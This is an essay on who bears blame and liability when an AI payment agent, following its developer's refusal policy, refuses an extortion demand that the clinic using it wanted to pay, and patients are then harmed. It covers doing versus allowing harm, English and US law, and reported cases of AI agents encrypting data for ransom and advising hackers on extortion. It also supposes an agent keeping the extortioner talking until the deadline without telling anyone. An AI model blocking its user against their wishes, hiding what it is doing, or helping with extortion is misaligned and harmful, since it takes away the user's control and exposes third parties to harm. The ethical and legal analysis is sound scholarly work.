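# Responsibility and compensation when an AI's refusal leads a threatener to carry out harm

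## What is the problem when an AI refuses a threatener's demand?

Extortion is the attempt to get money or some other concession by threatening harm. The threatener makes a demand, and the target complies or refuses. As organisations hand payments and negotiations to AI agents (software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human supervision), an agent may have to make that choice. Some agents may be threat-resistant, meaning that their developers designed them not to meet demands backed by threats. When such an agent refuses, the threatener may go ahead and harm people who had no say in the matter. The problem is then to decide who is responsible for that harm and how to compensate the victims without making future threats more profitable.

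### The clinic case

Suppose an extortioner steals the records of 5,000 patients from a clinic and demands $200,000 not to publish them. The clinic's director wants to pay, but an AI agent controls the clinic's payments. The agent's developer gave it a refusal policy, a rule fixed before any particular threat that it will not meet demands backed by threats. The agent refuses, the director cannot make it pay, and the extortioner publishes the records. Publication costs the patients $400 each, or $2 million in all.

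The director's wish to pay is understandable, because the demand comes to $40 a patient, a tenth of the harm. Let *p* be the chance of publication after a refusal and *q* the chance of publication after a payment. Paying costs $200,000 and reduces the expected harm by (*p* − *q*) × $2 million. For this threat alone, paying is better than refusing whenever *p* − *q* is greater than 0.1, even if the director has little trust in the extortioner's word. The clinic case assumes the simplest values, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, meaning that the extortioner publishes when refused and would have deleted the records if paid.

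The clinic would have paid the $200,000, but the patients lose the $2 million. The developer, whose rule determined which loss occurred, bears neither unless a court or a contract requires it to.

In a variant, the threatener holds one of the patients hostage, demands the same $200,000, and injures the hostage when the agent refuses. Money can't make up for a permanent injury the way $400 roughly makes up for a patient's leaked records, at least on the case's own figures. The hostage's loss also falls on one identifiable person, so a rule that seems sensible on average across many data thefts must also be justified to the person it leaves worst off.

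Five parties appear in both versions, and each had different options.

| Party | In the clinic case | What could have gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener | The extortioner | Could have left the records alone, made no threat, or dropped it after the refusal |
| AI system | The payment agent | Could have paid, or passed the decision to the director |
| Developer | The company that built the agent and decided how it responds to threats | Could have left the policy out, let customers switch it off, warned them about it, or advertised it to would-be extortioners |
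| User | The clinic, acting through its director | Could have guarded the records better, bought a different agent, or kept a bank account outside the agent's control |
| Third-party victims | The 5,000 patients, or the hostage | Almost nothing |

In an ordinary ransom case, one board of directors decides to refuse, delivers the refusal, and answers for the result. In the clinic case, the agent refuses, but the developer made that decision months or years earlier with no particular clinic in mind, and the user wanted the opposite. The developer may also be several firms. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, finds that when an AI diagnostic tool is made for a healthcare provider, one firm may train the underlying model, another adapt it, another prepare the data, and another write the surrounding software. The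 clinic case has a single company do all of this to keep the moral and legal questions clear.

### Why build an AI that refuses?

An extortioner who expects payment with probability *r* stands to gain *r* × $200,000, less the cost of stealing the records and the risk of arrest. An agent's reputation for paying pushes *r* towards 1, while a reputation for refusing pushes it towards 0, at which point the threat takes effort and earns nothing. The reputation also reaches further than a human payer's would, because a developer may sell the same agent to thousands of clients, and extortioners could then learn something about all of them from one payment. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* adds that an AI system that controls important financial resources gives others a reason to extort it, and if the system works by inferring what humans want, the most effective threat may be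 against whatever humans care about most, including their lives. On this reasoning, a developer who builds in refusal protects clients and their patients by deterring threats. Whether refusal deters threats in practice is an empirical question, best examined through the record from kidnapping and ransomware.

An AI may also refuse threats without anyone having planned it. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) had language models respond to threats against a user. In preliminary trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and the researchers had to rewrite the models' instructions to get more varied behaviour. Models also sometimes gave in to pointless threats, such as "do this or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas", and even strong models often did so about as readily as they gave in to real threats.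 The models named in the experiments include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so the pattern may well not hold for current systems. Still, a developer could release a model that refuses threats without having decided that it should, which would make it awkward to defend the refusal as a considered policy.

An AI that refuses a threatener's demand risks an executed threat, meaning that the threatener carries out the threatened harm after the refusal. A policy of refusing deters only threateners who believe the AI will follow it. An extortioner may never have heard of the policy, or may think it is a bluff. Another may carry out a threat to find out whether the AI will refuse a second time. Some act from spite. Baumann adds a strategic motive. A firm commitment not to give in makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish it and discourage others from adopting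 it. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and says such commitments might still be valuable. His own proposal, which Oesterheld and colleagues tested, is to deflect threats onto a harmless "surrogate goal". He also points out that it is quite difficult to tell threats apart from ordinary beneficial trade. A supplier who says "pay the overdue invoice or we stop deliveries" is not an extortioner, and an AI that treated the supplier as one would do damage without deterring any threats.

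In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, Alice may carry out the threat, which wastes her money and makes him worse off. Bob is both the person his agent acts for and the person harmed, so he at least had a say in how the agent would respond. The patients in the clinic case are also harmed if the threat is carried out, but they chose neither the agent nor its policy. They may benefit from any deterrence too, but nobody asked them whether they would accept the risk of harm in exchange.

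### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When an AI refuses a threatener's demand and the threatener then carries out the harm, there are four separate questions: who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who is legally liable, and who should pay. People often argue badly about such cases by answering one of these questions and claiming to have settled another.

Causation is the broadest of the four. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct, which the Law Commission calls factual causation. Many things in the clinic case pass that test, including the extortioner's act of publication, the agent's refusal, the developer's decision to install the policy, and the clinic's decisions to buy the agent and to keep the records on a networked computer. English law narrows these down by requiring that the harm be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the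 conduct, and by allowing a defendant to argue that an intervening cause broke the chain between the two. The extortioner's free and deliberate choice to publish is an obvious candidate for such a cause.

Blame is a judgement of someone's conduct, and it depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could reasonably have done instead. The extortioner intended the harm. The developer didn't intend it but presumably foresaw that someone would eventually be harmed this way, and may or may not have had a good enough reason to take that risk. The agent's refusal is clearly one of the causes, but it is hard to see what it would mean to blame a payment program.

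Sometimes nobody is legally liable for a harm even when its cause is clear. The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that passes a huge number of safety tests, goes on sale, and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The injury probably counts as foreseeable, since even a very small risk can be. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty of care (the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to expose others to harm), and the infant's family may have nobody to claim against. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap" and says such gaps are not unique to AI. People suffer harm every day for which nobody owes them anything in law, and the harder question is whether the law ought to close a given gap.

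Who should pay is a separate question. The extortioner owes the patients for their losses if anyone does, but an anonymous criminal in another country won't pay damages, so the patients could have a perfect claim and still receive nothing. An insurer or a public fund may pay in full without having done anything wrong. Who should pay depends partly on who can best bear or spread the loss and partly on how a payment would influence the next extortioner, neither of which has much to do with blame.

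Even if the patients would have been $2 million better off had the agent paid, the developer may have done nothing wrong. Everyone agrees that the extortioner is guilty, but others may still owe the patients something.

### Why the AI cannot owe damages

The patients cannot sue the agent, and nobody can prosecute it, because, as the Law Commission explains, AI systems in English law have no separate legal personality (the status that lets a human being or a company hold rights and owe duties). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, came to the same view in a statement that Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates to 7 July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce also concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable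 for an AI system's actions as such, in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. If a human payments clerk had wrongly turned the extortioner away in the course of the job, the patients could at least have tried to hold the clinic liable for the clerk's conduct. With an agent, they have to show that the clinic or the developer is itself at fault or liable on some other ground.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is meant to cover "non-deliberate AI harms". A refusal under a developer's policy is deliberate, but the developer doesn't intend the harm that follows, so reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the statement covers that harm. The point about legal personality doesn't depend on the answer.

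Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes artificial intelligence from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). Much of the motive is concern about liability. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor presented it as a way to keep companies from shifting the blame for their accidents onto the AI.

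California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses that worry more directly. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the clinic case, neither the developer nor the clinic could use that defence. Both could still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of other people's fault, including the extortioner's.

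The Law Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. It calls the idea potentially radical and says current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. Legal personality alone would change little for the patients. An AI system that owns nothing cannot pay $2 million, so the patients could collect on a judgment against it only if the law required someone else to provide money or insurance, and only up to that amount.

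### Has this happened?

A limited search of news coverage found no case in which an AI agent refused an extortion demand against its user's wishes and the threatener then harmed third parties. This is weak evidence that there has been none, because victims of extortion often have reasons to keep quiet and reporters might not mention that software made the decision.

In the nearest cases, the AI makes the demand rather than refusing it. The security firm Sysdig reported an attack, covered in The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, in which an AI agent broke into a company's servers through a known flaw, encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note asking for Bitcoin. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* explains that a human had still set up the infrastructure and chosen the victim. Sysdig sells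 products that detect attacks of this kind, and The Decoder found no independent confirmation of its account. The agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved it, so paying would not have brought the data back. In the notation used above, *p* and *q* were equal, and refusing would have lost the victim nothing that paying could have saved. The director in the clinic case may likewise be mistaken in being certain that payment will work.

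Arutz Sheva's *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית* reported that Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company and asked an AI agent how much the company could afford to pay. The agent's answer was roughly $500,000. When someone at the company replied that attacks of this type cost between $60,000 and $80,000, the agent interpreted the reply as an opening to negotiate and advised the hackers to present the payment as a sort of insurance rather than a fine. A person negotiated for the company. The evidence on what happens when a target refuses still comes from robberies, kidnappings and data thefts in which humans refused.

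## Is a refuser to blame for harm that someone else chooses to do?

In the clinic case, the extortioner freely chose to publish the records, so many people would say that whoever refused the demand is not to blame. Philosophers call this intervening agency, meaning a free and deliberate act by another person that comes between someone's conduct and the harm. It makes little sense to blame a payment program, so it is easier to begin with a human refuser. Suppose instead that the director controls the money, refuses the demand, and finds the next morning that the records of 5,000 patients are online.

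### Jim and the twenty captives

The best-known case is Bernard Williams's, from Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Jim, a traveller, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives and the other villagers beg Jim to accept (passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Good Deed*, 2011).

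A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, thinks Jim should shoot, because twenty deaths are worse than one. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains that, on this view, bringing about an outcome is morally no different from failing to prevent it. Williams calls the resulting doctrine "negative responsibility". Under this doctrine, if Jim voluntarily refuses, knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, he is responsible for the worse outcome. The relatives of the dead could tell him "You could have prevented it", and Williams agrees they would be right.

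Williams objects that the doctrine ignores Pedro's part in the killings. We can call the killings an outcome of Jim's refusal if Pedro would not have killed the captives had Jim accepted. That may make Jim responsible "in some sense". But Jim could have made the deaths happen only by making Pedro shoot, and a refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. Williams also objects that negative responsibility lets other people's projects, including vicious ones, determine what a person must do, and to an indefinite extent. Anyone prepared to threaten something terrible enough could dictate how a consequentialist behaves.

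This defends refusers less than it may appear to. Williams doesn't rely on the distinction between acting and failing to act, which he considers important but too unclear to help much in hard cases. He also finds it hard to imagine anyone thinking Jim could reply that the captives were none of his business.

An extortioner who claims that the clinic "forced" the publication is telling the same lie as the captain. In other ways Jim is a poor model for the director. By refusing, Jim avoids killing a man, while the director avoids paying $200,000, and it is much harder to see that payment as a betrayal of the director's deepest commitments. But the director has a reason to refuse that Jim lacks, because extortion is a trade and one payment may well encourage the next threat. Williams considers whether Jim's choice might influence others by setting a precedent, and finds this very implausible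 because the situation is so extraordinary. Stephen White observes in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* that Pedro is indifferent to what Jim decides, whereas in ordinary coercion the threatener wants a particular answer.

A consequentialist needn't side with the director who pays, because refusing may prevent losses elsewhere. On the clinic's figures, refusing costs $1.8 million more than paying, so a consequentialist would approve of refusing only if it were likely enough to prevent at least that much loss elsewhere.

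### Changing the demand

Alan Gewirth offers refusers a much stronger defence in a 1981 paper on absolute rights. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth holds that the mother's right is absolute and that Abrams must refuse. He answers the charge that Abrams would then be responsible for the city's destruction with the "principle of the intervening action", which holds that when another person knowingly and deliberately does the harm, the moral responsibility belongs to that person. He argues that Abrams is not responsible for the deaths because his refusal leads to them only through "the intervening lethal actions of the terrorists" (quoted in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, 2022).

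It is easy to agree about Abrams, which may be because the terrorists made a free choice or because torturing one's mother to death is so terrible. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, separated these explanations by asking what the principle would imply if Abrams refused a much less important demand. He concluded that the principle gives the wrong result in that case.

The same test can be applied to the clinic by changing the demand while keeping the threat to publish 5,000 records if the director refuses. If the extortioner wanted the address of a former patient who is hiding from a violent husband, most people would probably think the director right to refuse, and would blame the extortioner alone for the publication. If the extortioner wanted the clinic to change the colour of its website for a day, a director who refused would seem badly at fault. The extortioner's choice is equally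 free in both versions, so it can't explain why the judgements differ. The harm that complying would do, and who would suffer it, explain the difference much better. The demand for $200,000 falls somewhere in between, and on the figures alone it is closer to the website than to the address, though the comparison shifts if paying would bring further threats.

A defender of Gewirth could restrict the principle to cases where complying would violate somebody's rights. The teaching notes from Pomona College point out that if the principle is wrong about responsibility in other cases, it is unclear why we should trust it in these. The restricted version also wouldn't help the director, because handing over the clinic's money does not in itself violate a patient's rights.

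The notes raise another problem. If Abrams gives in, his own deliberate act comes between the terrorists' threat and his mother's death, so on Gewirth's principle he is completely responsible for killing her. The terrorists who arranged it would apparently bear no responsibility for her death.

This matters for extortion because people often defend refusal by pointing out that ransoms pay for further crimes. Suppose the clinic pays, and the extortioner spends the $200,000 on attacking a hospital. The attack, like the publication, is a criminal's free and deliberate act. If the extortioner's choice clears a refuser of blame for the publication, it also clears a payer of blame for the attack. So a defender of refusal who relies on intervening agency can't consistently claim that those who pay share the blame for what their money finances.

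### When a threatener uses other people as leverage

In the clinic case, the extortioner pressures the director by endangering the patients. Bazargan (2014), in *Moral Coercion*, studies this tactic through two main cases. In HOSTAGE, a villain will kill fifty hostages unless someone else kills the villain's innocent enemy. In SHIELD, a villain sets out to kill an innocent enemy while holding three children in front of herself, so that she can be stopped only by shooting through the children. SHIELD involves no demand, so an AI that refuses only explicit demands would have nothing to refuse. But in both cases, the villain deliberately makes it impossible to prevent both harms, hoping that a decent person will choose the lesser harm, which is the one she wants.

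He calls this moral coercion and argues that it wrongs the person under pressure as well as the people in danger, because it uses that person's concern for others as a tool. The tactic wouldn't work on someone who didn't care about the hostages. A refusal policy can be seen as an attempt to make an AI system equally immune to the tactic, even though its developer does care.

Bazargan thinks that the villain is more responsible than the person she coerces, since the villain could have chosen to cause neither harm, but he denies that coercion in itself reduces the coerced person's responsibility. In ALLEY, a villain throws a bomb towards thirty children trapped in a dead end. She knows that a passer-by will grab it and throw it in the only other direction, where it will kill a bystander who is her enemy. In ALLEY 2, there is no villain, and the bomb is left over from a war and rolls off a roof.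 The passer-by does the same thing in both cases and may see the same thing too, so it would be strange to call the passer-by less responsible when a villain is behind it. Bazargan thinks the bystander's family should claim compensation from the villain if they can reach her. If they can't, the passer-by may owe them something, even though throwing the bomb was the right thing to do.

His argument is about people who give in, but a similar comparison applies to people who refuse. Suppose a faulty server will release the clinic's records tonight unless the director spends $200,000 on an emergency repair. A director who declined would owe the patients a very good explanation. If the presence of a wrongdoer doesn't in itself reduce responsibility, a director who refuses to pay an extortioner owes them one too. The director may have a better explanation in the extortion case, because paying an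 extortioner can encourage more extortion, a risk that paying for a repair doesn't carry.

Bazargan adds that people have a limited prerogative not to let others use them, so they may refuse to give in even when giving in would produce a somewhat better outcome. This prerogative is enough to justify refusing only when the harms on each side are fairly close. In the clinic case the harm to the patients is ten times the payment, so the director would need some other reason as well.

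He mentions demands for money but sets them aside. In his example, a villain will kill an innocent person unless someone hands over a thousand dollars. Paying doesn't wrong any third party, so he treats this as only "partial" moral coercion, although he expects his account to have implications for it. One implication is that if the moral reasons for giving in are decisive, refusing is wrong, however unjust it was of the villain to force the choice.

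White discusses a case almost exactly like the clinic's. A mugger threatens to shoot a bystander unless you hand over your money, you refuse, and the mugger shoots. White thinks the mugger is "primarily to blame", but sees no reason to think you would be "entirely blameless", since it may be reasonable to criticise you for callous disregard of the bystander's life. On his general account of coercion, everyone is responsible for making sure that their own conduct is permissible, and by issuing the threat, the mugger refuses to take on that task and imposes it on you. White argues that you shouldn't have to bear this responsibility, but that you do, because you can't responsibly decide what to do with your money while ignoring the bystander.

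This seems right but incomplete, and it also explains why the director has a grievance against the extortioner even if the clinic loses no money. But White's verdict rests on an intuition about a single encounter in the street, where keeping a wallet looks like a poor reason to risk somebody's life. If the refuser had good evidence that muggers on that street give up after a few refusals, the charge of callousness would be weaker. Likewise, the extortioner publishes the records whatever the director's reason for refusing, but refusing in order to protect this year's budget is callous, while refusing because payment would probably bring extortioners to other clinics may be a mistake but isn't callous.

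### Does a later wrongdoer reduce an earlier person's responsibility?

Many people still feel that a person is less at fault for a harm if their act leads to it only through someone else's decision. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016), by the same philosopher under a later surname, examines this feeling. It quotes the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who called the feeling part of "an ingrained view of the world" and admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious". The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré turned it into a principle about when a second person's free and informed act relieves the first of criminal responsibility. This principle is closely related to the legal doctrine of superseding cause.

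Bazargan-Forward argues that the later person's act makes that person's own conduct worse, but leaves open whether it makes the earlier person's conduct less bad. A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, but also wrongs the worker, who never wanted to contribute to any damage and may now have to pay for it. The worker cannot wrong the vandal in the same way, because he could not make the vandal take the opportunity he left, while the vandal made him a contributor by taking it. If a strong wind had pushed the bulldozer instead, the worker would have been just as careless, but nobody would have wronged him.

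The extortioner may similarly do a further wrong to the director by making the director answerable for the patients' losses. But the account only covers people whose earlier conduct was itself wrong because of the risk it created. Leaving the keys in the bulldozer was plainly careless. The account can't settle whether refusing an extortioner is wrong, which is the point in dispute. The bulldozer case is a better comparison for a clinic that left its records unprotected.

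Adam Hosein has defended a principle called Weak Intervening Agency, which holds that people bear less responsibility for a harm the less proximate they are to it. The earlier person's responsibility therefore falls when someone else intervenes. It falls further as more people intervene, and falls less if the person who intervenes is acting under duress. Hosein developed the principle for the ethics of war, to explain why soldiers may not kill most of the civilians who contribute to an unjust war effort.

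In the reply to Hosein, ten people know that the owner of a house is trapped inside, and they decide to build up a small fire until it kills her. On Hosein's principle, if they stand in a line and pass logs to the person nearest the flames, the person at the far end is much less responsible than the one who throws the logs, but if they stand in a circle and each throws logs directly, they are all equally responsible. It is hard to believe that their arrangement matters so much. A better explanation for why people far back in a chain of events seem less responsible is that they usually can't foresee as well what will happen. A shop assistant who sells a gun rarely knows what the buyer will do with it, but a friend who lends a gun to a man who has just said he will murder someone does know. Hosein accepts that the friend remains liable.

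The people in these examples supply the means of a killing, while a refuser supplies nothing, so the comparison is only rough. Still, even on Hosein's view, a single intervening choice wouldn't clear the director of blame. The extortioner announced in advance what would follow a refusal, so the director could foresee the harm about as clearly as anyone can. If blame depends on foreseeability, it depends partly on *p* and *q*, the chances of publication after a refusal and after a payment. The larger the gap the director had reason to expect between them, the more a refusal needs explaining.

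### Blame is not a fixed sum

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) gives good reason to doubt that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between a refuser and a threatener. If the amount isn't fixed, people who are reluctant to blame a refuser because it seems to reduce the threatener's blame can blame the refuser without blaming the threatener any less.

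In Blomberg's case Testimony, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the urge but freely decides to kill him. In Lone Killer, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success. In both cases Stringer directly controls only his own body, whether he is speaking or pulling a trigger. He also intends the death in both, foresees it equally well, and causes it in the way he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both. Omar is presumably fully to blame as well, because being "fully" blameworthy means having no excuse and deserving blame in proportion to the wrong one intended and foresaw, which can be true of more than one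 person.

Many philosophers disagree with Blomberg and would hold Stringer responsible only for telling Omar or for the resulting death, and Omar alone responsible for the act of killing. Blomberg also accepts that the law would let Stringer off. But someone who rejects his claim about Stringer can still agree that Omar is no less guilty because Stringer is guilty too.

The director is far less to blame than Stringer, because the director neither wanted the publication nor persuaded anyone to carry it out. Blomberg sets aside failures to act, but he thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing is to blame for it to a lesser degree. If that extends to refusals, the extortioner is fully to blame for the publication, and the director is to blame a little, a good deal or not at all, depending on the reasons for refusing. Any blame the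 director bears does not excuse the extortioner. Whether patients, journalists or juries actually assign blame this way is an empirical question that philosophical examples can't answer.

Compensation works differently from blame. The patients' loss is a fixed sum, so whatever the clinic pays them reduces what they need from the extortioner by the same amount. The share of compensation each party pays therefore doesn't show how much of the blame it bears.

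In the hostage variant, even a director with excellent reasons for refusing would have to face someone with a permanent injury. White accepts that refusing may sometimes be right and that the refuser is then not to blame, but he thinks we may still expect the refuser to answer for letting the threatener go ahead. A director could do that by explaining to the hostage what the evidence was and why it seemed good enough. When an AI agent refuses, the director, who would have paid, has no such reasons to give, and the developer who chose the policy had never heard of the hostage.

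## How is blame divided between the developer and the user who wanted to comply?

A director who refuses to pay an extortioner makes one decision and can be asked to explain it. When an AI agent refuses and the director wanted to pay, there are three things to judge: the agent declined to pay, the developer designed it to decline, and the design stopped a director who would otherwise have paid. The first two look like merely allowing the harm. Stopping the director from paying seems worse, and most of the disagreement about the developer's blame is over whether it is.

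### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who fails to throw a lifebelt allows it. Many people think doing harm is harder to justify, though consequentialists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes influential accounts by Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm.

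According to Foot, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by removing something that would have stopped it. She thinks doing harm is harder to justify because it violates a right against interference, and such rights are usually stronger than rights to help. Quinn asks whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to accept than killing because the victim loses only life he would have had with the other person's help, and because giving that help would have interfered with the helper.

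Taken alone, the agent's refusal counts as allowing the publication, because the extortioner started the sequence and the agent failed to stop it. But one of Kamm's features is missing, since we usually excuse people from helping because their time and money are their own, and the agent has no time or money of its own. The $200,000 belonged to the clinic, which wanted to pay. Kamm notes that a justification based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences.

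Writing a refusal policy is an action, but people can also allow harm by acting. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, a benefactor phones her attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child starves. She lets the child die, even though she had to pick up the phone to do it. A developer who programs its own payment service never to pay ransoms seems to be in much the same position.

A developer who wants its agent to refuse is as responsible for the refusal as if it had refused in person. In Quinn's example, you are on a train, hurrying to save some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive. Quinn thinks you kill that person, though you do nothing, because the train is acting on your behalf. The agent likewise acts on the developer's behalf when it refuses. But the developer has still only declined to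 help, unless its agent also obstructed someone who would have helped.

### Is blocking a rescue doing harm?

*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan 1993) examines what happens when someone takes protection away. In one case, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net below and goes to help elsewhere. The person's enemy pulls the net away, and the person dies. Most people would say that the enemy killed him, although the enemy never touched him. "I only removed an obstacle" is a poor defence in general. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier.

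A similar argument applies against the developer. Had the director been free to pay, the patients would have been safe without any help from the developer. The design took that protection away. In Kamm's terms, the patients lost something they would have had through the director's help, so the developer can't say that they lost only what it declined to give them.

*Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, a reply to Helen Frowe's book *Defensive Killing*, describes an even closer case. A cart is rolling downhill towards Vicky. Ollie is sitting in her only escape route, and Abel is standing near a button that would raise a fence to protect her. Neither touched the cart. Frowe counts Ollie as a threat to Vicky because she would get away if he weren't there, and the reply agrees. Abel only fails to save her. An agent with sole control of the clinic's money is more like Ollie than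 Abel, though it blocks a rescuer rather than the victim.

Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count as doing harm or allowing it. On McMahan's test, a person who removes protection merely allows harm if they also provided that protection, and if it either needed more from them or had not yet begun to work. For example, suppose a man's accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save people in a remote village. If the man phones to stop the payment, he allows the villagers to die, because the money was his and hadn't yet been sent. In the clinic case, by contrast, the owner of the money wants to send it, and the supplier of the accounting software prevents this. If McMahan's test extends to protection that nobody has yet put in place, the developer did harm.

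Matthew Hanser puts "preventing people from being saved" in a category of its own. He thinks it is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources needed for the rescue didn't belong to the person who prevented it. Timothy Hall also thinks much depends on who had a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place such cases between doing and allowing harm, and would require people to give up more to avoid them than to avoid merely allowing harm.

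Samuel Rickless disagrees with all of them. He thinks removing a barrier to an existing threat merely allows harm, and that we judge the man with the net harshly because of his malice. If a passer-by moved the net to save five other people, Rickless would say she let the first person die. The developer has no malice toward the patients and can also claim to be protecting others. But the five people in Rickless's example are already in danger, while a refusal policy protects only unidentifiable future targets, and may not protect even them.

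McMahan, Hanser and Hall all give weight to whose resource it was, and the money belonged to the clinic. That is a good reason to think blocking the director is worse than failing to help, whatever we call it, and it would be a mistake to rest everything on the label. In a passage reprinted in *doing and allowing*, a page of quotations, McMahan finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

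### What the developer can say in reply

The developer may say that it only withheld its own tool. Whether that is true depends on what would have happened if the agent had crashed that morning. If the director could then have paid through the clinic's bank, the working agent blocked the payment. If the agent was the clinic's only means of buying and sending cryptocurrency, a crash would have left the patients no better off, and the developer only withheld its tool.

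The test should compare the outcome with what would have happened at the same clinic on the same day without a working agent, rather than in a world where nobody had built the agent. In an example from Shelly Kagan, a new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. The king only lets him die, even though the brother would have had the throne if the king had never been born. It also doesn't help the developer that the clinic would otherwise have bought a rival's agent that also refuses. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines a torturer whose colleague would have done the job if he had stayed at home, and the torturer is no less guilty for that.

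Fiona Woollard argues that norms that don't exist yet will partly determine how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to people who design and use machines. If people expect payment software to obey the owner of the money, software that refuses interferes with the owner. If refusal becomes a familiar feature, like a time lock on a safe, the owner has a weaker complaint.

The developer may also reply that the clinic could have paid by other means. Let *a* be the chance that the director could and would have done so before the deadline, and let *p* and *q* be the chances of publication after a refusal and after a payment. Compared with an agent that obeyed the director, the design adds (1 − *a*) × (*p* − *q*) × $2 million to the patients' expected loss. If *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, as the clinic case assumes, this is $2 million when *a* is 0, $1 million when it is 0.5 and $200,000 when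 it is 0.9.

A clinic with a second bank account and three days to act has a high *a*, while one with six hours, overnight, has a low *a*. The agent's behaviour also matters. If it tells the director immediately that it won't pay, the director can use all the available time. If it keeps the extortioner talking until the deadline without telling anyone, it uses up the time the developer's reply depends on.

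Finally, the developer can point out that the clinic accepted the terms. This is a good reply if the policy was stated clearly, other products were available, and the clinic could have kept some way to override the agent, but a poor one if the policy was buried in the contract while the sales material promised that the agent would pay whatever the clinic told it to. Even if the clinic agreed to the policy for stolen data, it may not have agreed to it for threats to somebody's life. It isn't unfair in itself that the director couldn't switch the policy off once the threat arrived, because a policy that customers can drop under pressure doesn't deter threats.

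Even a developer that was blameless when it sold the agent may be to blame later. Ollie might have sat down before he could have known about the cart. If he then finds out and stays put when he could easily move, he becomes responsible for the threat continuing. Similarly, the director might phone the developer and ask it to release the money. If it agrees, extortioners may learn that it gives way whenever a director pleads. But if few extortioners have heard of the policy and nobody would hear of the exception, that risk is small, and a developer that refuses looks a lot like Ollie refusing to stand up. The developer also has more reason to act than an outsider, because it created the obstacle. Jason Hanna's example of a poisoner supports this. Someone who has poisoned a teapot must warn the person about to drink from it, even if she could save five drowning people instead.

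In *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands*, Volokh (2022) argues that the law should generally protect people who defy criminals' demands, even when their defiance endangers bystanders, because otherwise it would help criminals to dominate them. The developer can't use this argument to defend its policy as a protection of the director's liberty, because the argument concerns people who want to defy the criminal and the director wanted to comply. The developer can still use Volokh's other argument, that backing criminals' demands encourages more of them.

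### The user's share

The clinic chose the agent, and its share of the blame depends first on what it knew. If the director understood the policy and installed the agent anyway, the clinic in effect refused in advance. The director's wish to pay once the threat arrives shows concern for the patients but doesn't undo that choice. If the developer kept quiet about the policy, the clinic's blame depends on whether it should have asked. A small practice buying a standard product had little reason to ask, but a hospital group with its own lawyers and security staff probably did.

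Giving the agent sole control over payments was risky even if the clinic didn't know about the refusal policy. Software breaks down and misreads instructions, so an ordinary fault could also have stopped the payment. The clinic is therefore somewhat to blame for having no other way to pay in an emergency, but much less than if it had knowingly accepted that the agent would refuse.

Weak security is a separate fault, and the clinic is to blame for it even if the developer alone was responsible for the refusal.

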